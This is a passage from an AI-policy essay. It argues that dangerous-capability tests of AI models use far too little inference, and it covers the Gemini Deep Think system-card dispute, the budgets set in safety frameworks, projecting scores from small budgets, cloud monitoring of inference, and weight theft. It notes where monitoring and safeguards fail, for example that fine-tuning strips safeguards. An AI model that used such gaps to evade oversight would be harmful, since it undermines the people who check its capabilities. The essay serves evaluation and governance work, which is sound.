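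Caparelli Piochi would also make developers declare the most reasoning that a customer can request in one call, and prove it with signed technical specifications and logs. This would help regulators choose realistic tests, but it wouldn't limit what an agent can do over many calls. For example, an agent could use 27 million tokens in 270 calls of 100,000 each. The declaration also wouldn't work for open models, whose users set their own limits, so Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers of those models publish a statement instead.

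### Watch large inference use

If a capability appears only when someone uses a great deal of inference, the cloud company that supplies the computing may be the first to see it. Goemans and colleagues describe how a cloud company could monitor its customers by checking who they are, scanning a selected part of their activity for signs of misuse, or looking for unusual patterns of computing.

Each method is weak alone. Identity checks raise privacy problems, and scanning is difficult when customers rent the hardware and run their own models. Unusual compute use is a useful signal only if misuse takes much more compute than ordinary work, which may no longer be true because legitimate software agents also use millions of tokens on a task. Goemans and colleagues think the methods are most promising together. A spike in compute use and a warning from the scanner might justify checking the records,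 unless the activity fits what a verified customer normally does.

Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. The 15 include any method whose technology exists in commercial products, whether or not a regulator could rely on it. A second person rated seven of the 20 and gave the same rating as Ansari on five. None of the 20 was adequate against a government that has advanced capabilities and runs the model itself, and people who fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards.

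## At what inference budget should a model be tested for danger?

Noam Brown thinks people who test models for dangerous capabilities usually allow far too little inference. In the Stanford slides, Brown writes that tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons typically use less than $100 of inference. A determined government could easily spend $10 million, or 100,000 times as much.

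AI companies commit to such tests in safety frameworks, published policies that define dangerous levels of capability and the precautions for each. Brown told No Priors in June 2026 that most frameworks don't address the inference budget for the tests, though some do better than others. Many took shape around the time of ChatGPT's release, when extra inference added little to a model's abilities. He declined to say whether companies should hold models back because of this gap.

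In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at ICML 2026, Brown proposes that developers publish curves of performance against compute and update their frameworks to account for realistic use with large budgets. The release of GPT-5.5 partly prompted the argument. In OpenAI's published table, GPT-5.5 scored only a few points higher than GPT-5.4 on some tests. But GPT-5.4 reasoned for much longer at its highest setting, so the table didn't show how much better GPT-5.5 was for the same amount of reasoning. A table like that could also fail to show a rise in dangerous capability.

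Brown's example of a hidden capability comes from mathematics. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Other people then got the disproof from GPT-5.5, which was already public, by asking it for possible strategies and steering it toward a promising one. Their search was easier because they knew that a disproof existed. Brown guesses that exploring every strategy automatically would have cost $1,000 to $100,000. If the guess is right, a test capped at $100 would have missed the ability.

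### The Deep Think dispute

Brown had made the same argument earlier in 2026, when critics attacked Google over Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that Google says explores several hypotheses in parallel. According to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the first version of Deep Think spent 100 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and scored 45.1%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

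Google released an upgrade on February 12, 2026 (TestingCatalog, *Google opens Gemini 3 Deep Think API in early access*, 2026). Google reported that the new version scored 84.6% on the same puzzles. AI Ultra subscribers could use it immediately, and selected researchers and companies could apply for API access.

Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* recounts the dispute. Google published no safety results with the upgrade, although it had released an earlier version with the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode asked about the missing system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. He added that companies have little reason to disclose risks if those that disclose nothing escape criticism. Google answered that its framework didn't technically require new tests, but that it had run some and would share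 them.

Brown replied that the critics were missing the point, because anyone willing to build a scaffold, software that combines many queries to a model, could already get capabilities far beyond Deep Think's by using even more inference. He proposed measuring models with a large budget from the start, for example $1,000 and a very good scaffold. Deep Think would then probably add little danger beyond that of Gemini 3 Pro, apart from giving casual users a good scaffold.

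Mowshowitz thought this exception mattered because much of the effort in using more inference goes into working out how to do it. If Google's scaffold was no better than what outsiders could build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with such a scaffold when it first released the model. If the scaffold was better, it needed its own tests.

Brown's reply also wrongly assumed that Deep Think was the old model with more inference. The upgrade ran on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 77.1% without Deep Think at about a dollar per puzzle. The new model alone accounted for 46 of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the upgraded Deep Think. When Google increased spending on the old model a hundredfold, its score rose only to 45.1%, so outsiders combining queries to it would probably have fallen far short of the upgrade's 84.6%. The critics were therefore right to ask for tests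 in this case, even if Brown is right that a mode using more inference shouldn't surprise the developer's testers.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported the promised results. Google tested the model mainly in Deep Think mode and concluded that it had not reached any of the framework's critical levels. In hacking tests, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary model once Google accounted for inference costs, and it was no more capable "even at high levels of inference".

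This seems to conflict with the AI Security Institute's finding that larger budgets greatly improve hacking agents, possibly because Deep Think uses its compute to explore hypotheses in parallel, while a hacking agent needs a long sequence of steps that depend on each other. The card gives no budgets, so readers can't tell how high the "high levels" were.

### What the frameworks say about budgets

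In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google says it seeks to test models with "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", so that it measures the systems people are likely to build with them. The word "appropriate" leaves the amount of compute to the testers. Google also concedes that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do, and says this calls for conservative tests. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try harder than Google.

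The Deep Think dispute also illustrates a gap in the framework. Google checks whether a model has become more capable after each round of post-training, but a new mode that only uses more inference involves no training and so might not trigger this check. Google says in the model card that it also tests models when it detects a significant jump in capability, which could cover such a mode.

Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level as a safety buffer. It assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level. For this to hold, the buffer must cover both the progress of new models and the difference between the testers' inference budget and an attacker's. A buffer sized only for progress could already be too small at release.

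OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking. The company says that "with the right tools and access" Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without guidance. This description doesn't specify an inference budget. OpenAI was already revising its framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so it has an opportunity to add one.

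Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports and for outside experts to review them. Those reviewers could ask how much inference each test used. Reports on individual models are also becoming more detailed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has separate sections on how testers drew out the model's abilities, whereas the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro had nine pages.

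### How to project from small budgets

Brown doesn't expect companies to spend $10 million on each test question. In his slides, he proposes that they test at affordable budgets and extrapolate to larger ones. He thinks extrapolation is plausible because the AI Security Institute's curves rise fairly smoothly up to 100 million tokens, but he says there has been little research on it.

In an invented example with 100 hacking tasks, each tenfold increase in budget adds 8 points, which is within the range McFadyen and colleagues found on several hard tests.

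| Budget per task | Cost of running all 100 tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100 | 10% |
| $10 | $1,000 | 18% |
| $100 | $10,000 | 26% |
| $1,000 | $100,000 | 34% |
| $10,000 | $1 million | 42% |
| $10 million | $1 billion | 66%, projected |

Suppose the developer considers a model dangerous if it solves half the tasks. At $100 per task, the model solves far fewer than half, but it is projected to solve at least half at $10 million per task.

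With 100 tasks, chance alone can move each measured score by several points, and the resulting error in the projection grows as the line is extended. If the errors at different budgets are independent, a developer who tested only the three smallest budgets would have a 95% range of about 33% to 99% for the projected score at $10 million, which is almost useless. Testing all five budgets would narrow the range to about 52% to 80%. The two extra budgets would cost $1.1 million, compared with $1 billion for running the tasks at $10 million each.

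These ranges assume that the line is straight. If each gain after $100 were a fifth smaller than the one before, the model would solve only about 48% of the tasks at $10 million and would pass. At $10,000 this curve would differ from the straight line by less than 5 points, about the size of the chance error, so even the million-dollar test couldn't reliably tell them apart. A projection should therefore report several plausible curves.

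### Where projections fail

A model's score can stop rising as its inference budget grows, for example when a question depends on remembering a fact. Brown puts Sudoku at the other extreme, since a program that keeps guessing and checking must eventually solve any puzzle. But a puzzle with 50 empty squares has 9^50, or about 5 × 10^47, ways to fill them, so a program that only guessed would score near zero at any practical budget.

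How far a projection can be trusted therefore depends on the kind of danger. A hacker can run an exploit and see whether it works, so repeated attempts can succeed. Someone making a biological weapon needs laboratory work to find out whether a step succeeds, and more tokens can't replace that. Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, even in Deep Think mode, gave accurate information about such weapons, but that its instructions for critical stages weren't new or complete enough to help attackers significantly.

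A low budget can also hide an ability completely. Suppose a model fails a task in all 100 of its attempts at $1 each. A model with a success rate of one in a thousand would do this 90% of the time, and a model with a rate of one in a million would do it almost every time, so the 100 failures can't show which of the two the developer has. With 10,000 attempts and a way to check them, the first model would almost certainly succeed at least once, while the second would have a 1% chance.

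Long tasks present the same problem. No model finished the AI Security Institute's simulated 20-hour attack on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who counted only completed attacks at smaller budgets would have recorded nothing but zeros and had no trend to project. Counting completed stages would give a trend, but it would still miss a difficulty that arises only near the end.

The time a test takes is a harder problem to solve than its cost. Brown points out that the only sure way to learn what an agent will do after a month is to run it for a month. Companies now release models every two or three months, so by the end of a six-month test the model would have been replaced at least once. Brown says that when a command for giving models long-running goals came out, people didn't see its importance until their first runs finished about a week later. A model's behavior could also change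 late in a run, which a capability score wouldn't predict.

A company could start the longest tests before release and continue them afterward, tightening its safeguards if the results were bad. Google says it assesses risks both before and after deployment. Tightening safeguards after release works for a model that runs on the company's own computers, but a developer that has published a model's weights (its trained parameters) can't take them back.

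### Which attacker, and at what cost?

Testing at $10 million per task could also exaggerate the danger. A government with that much money could instead hire 50 specialists for a year at $200,000 each. The model adds danger only if it does better than they would or does something they can't. METR's comparisons suggest that agents usually do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so a model with a high score at a large budget might add less danger than it appears to.

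Most of the groups that companies worry about have far less money, so $10 million per task is the wrong budget for testing what a model lets them do. For example, Google's critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is about how much a model helps actors with low to medium resources, compared with what they could do without generative AI (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). A framework would be clearer if it named a budget for each kind of attacker.

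Even to test what a criminal with $100 could do, a tester should spend more than $100, because the same capability will get cheaper while the model is in use or soon afterward. If the cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, $100 will buy in two years what $2,500 to $10,000 buys now. A developer could afford that for a small set of important tasks, and a projection from that level to a government's budget would cover three or four tenfold increases instead of the five from $100.

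False alarms also cause problems. Safeguards can block legitimate users, and Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%. Competition also discourages developers from delaying a release for more tests. But a company can too easily excuse a risky release by pointing to what others offer. Under Google's framework, the company can count a model as adding little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Brown's defense of Deep Think relies on similar reasoning, and if every company used it, capabilities could rise step by step without any one release seeming to add much risk.

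### Stolen weights and scarce chips

If the most dangerous uses of a model take a lot of inference, someone who steals its weights also needs the chips to run it. Brown concludes in the slides that weights are becoming relatively less important and that inference capacity is a strategic advantage, though he adds that securing them "still matters enormously".

DeepSeek's training figures imply a price of about $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, a $100 task takes 50 GPU-hours, which a thief could easily rent, while a $10 million task takes 5 million, or about 7,000 chips running for a month. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from the time of o3, argues that terrorists would struggle to pay for much output from a stolen model, and that between two governments, the one with more chips and electricity could get more out of it. But the post also notes that models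 that rely on inference may be smaller and therefore easier to steal.

Protecting weights remains important because theft removes the safeguards. When a customer spends $10 million through a company's service, the company can check the records and refuse dangerous requests. It can do neither when a thief runs the model privately. Rijo reports that Google's latest framework raised the recommended security at three kinds of critical level to protect against insiders and non-government groups. Governments are harder to stop, and they can best afford to run a stolen model at a large budget.

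A commenter on the post disputes that expensive inference will protect stolen models for long. The commenter expects companies to distill costly reasoning into models that are cheap to run, which a thief could use with far fewer chips.
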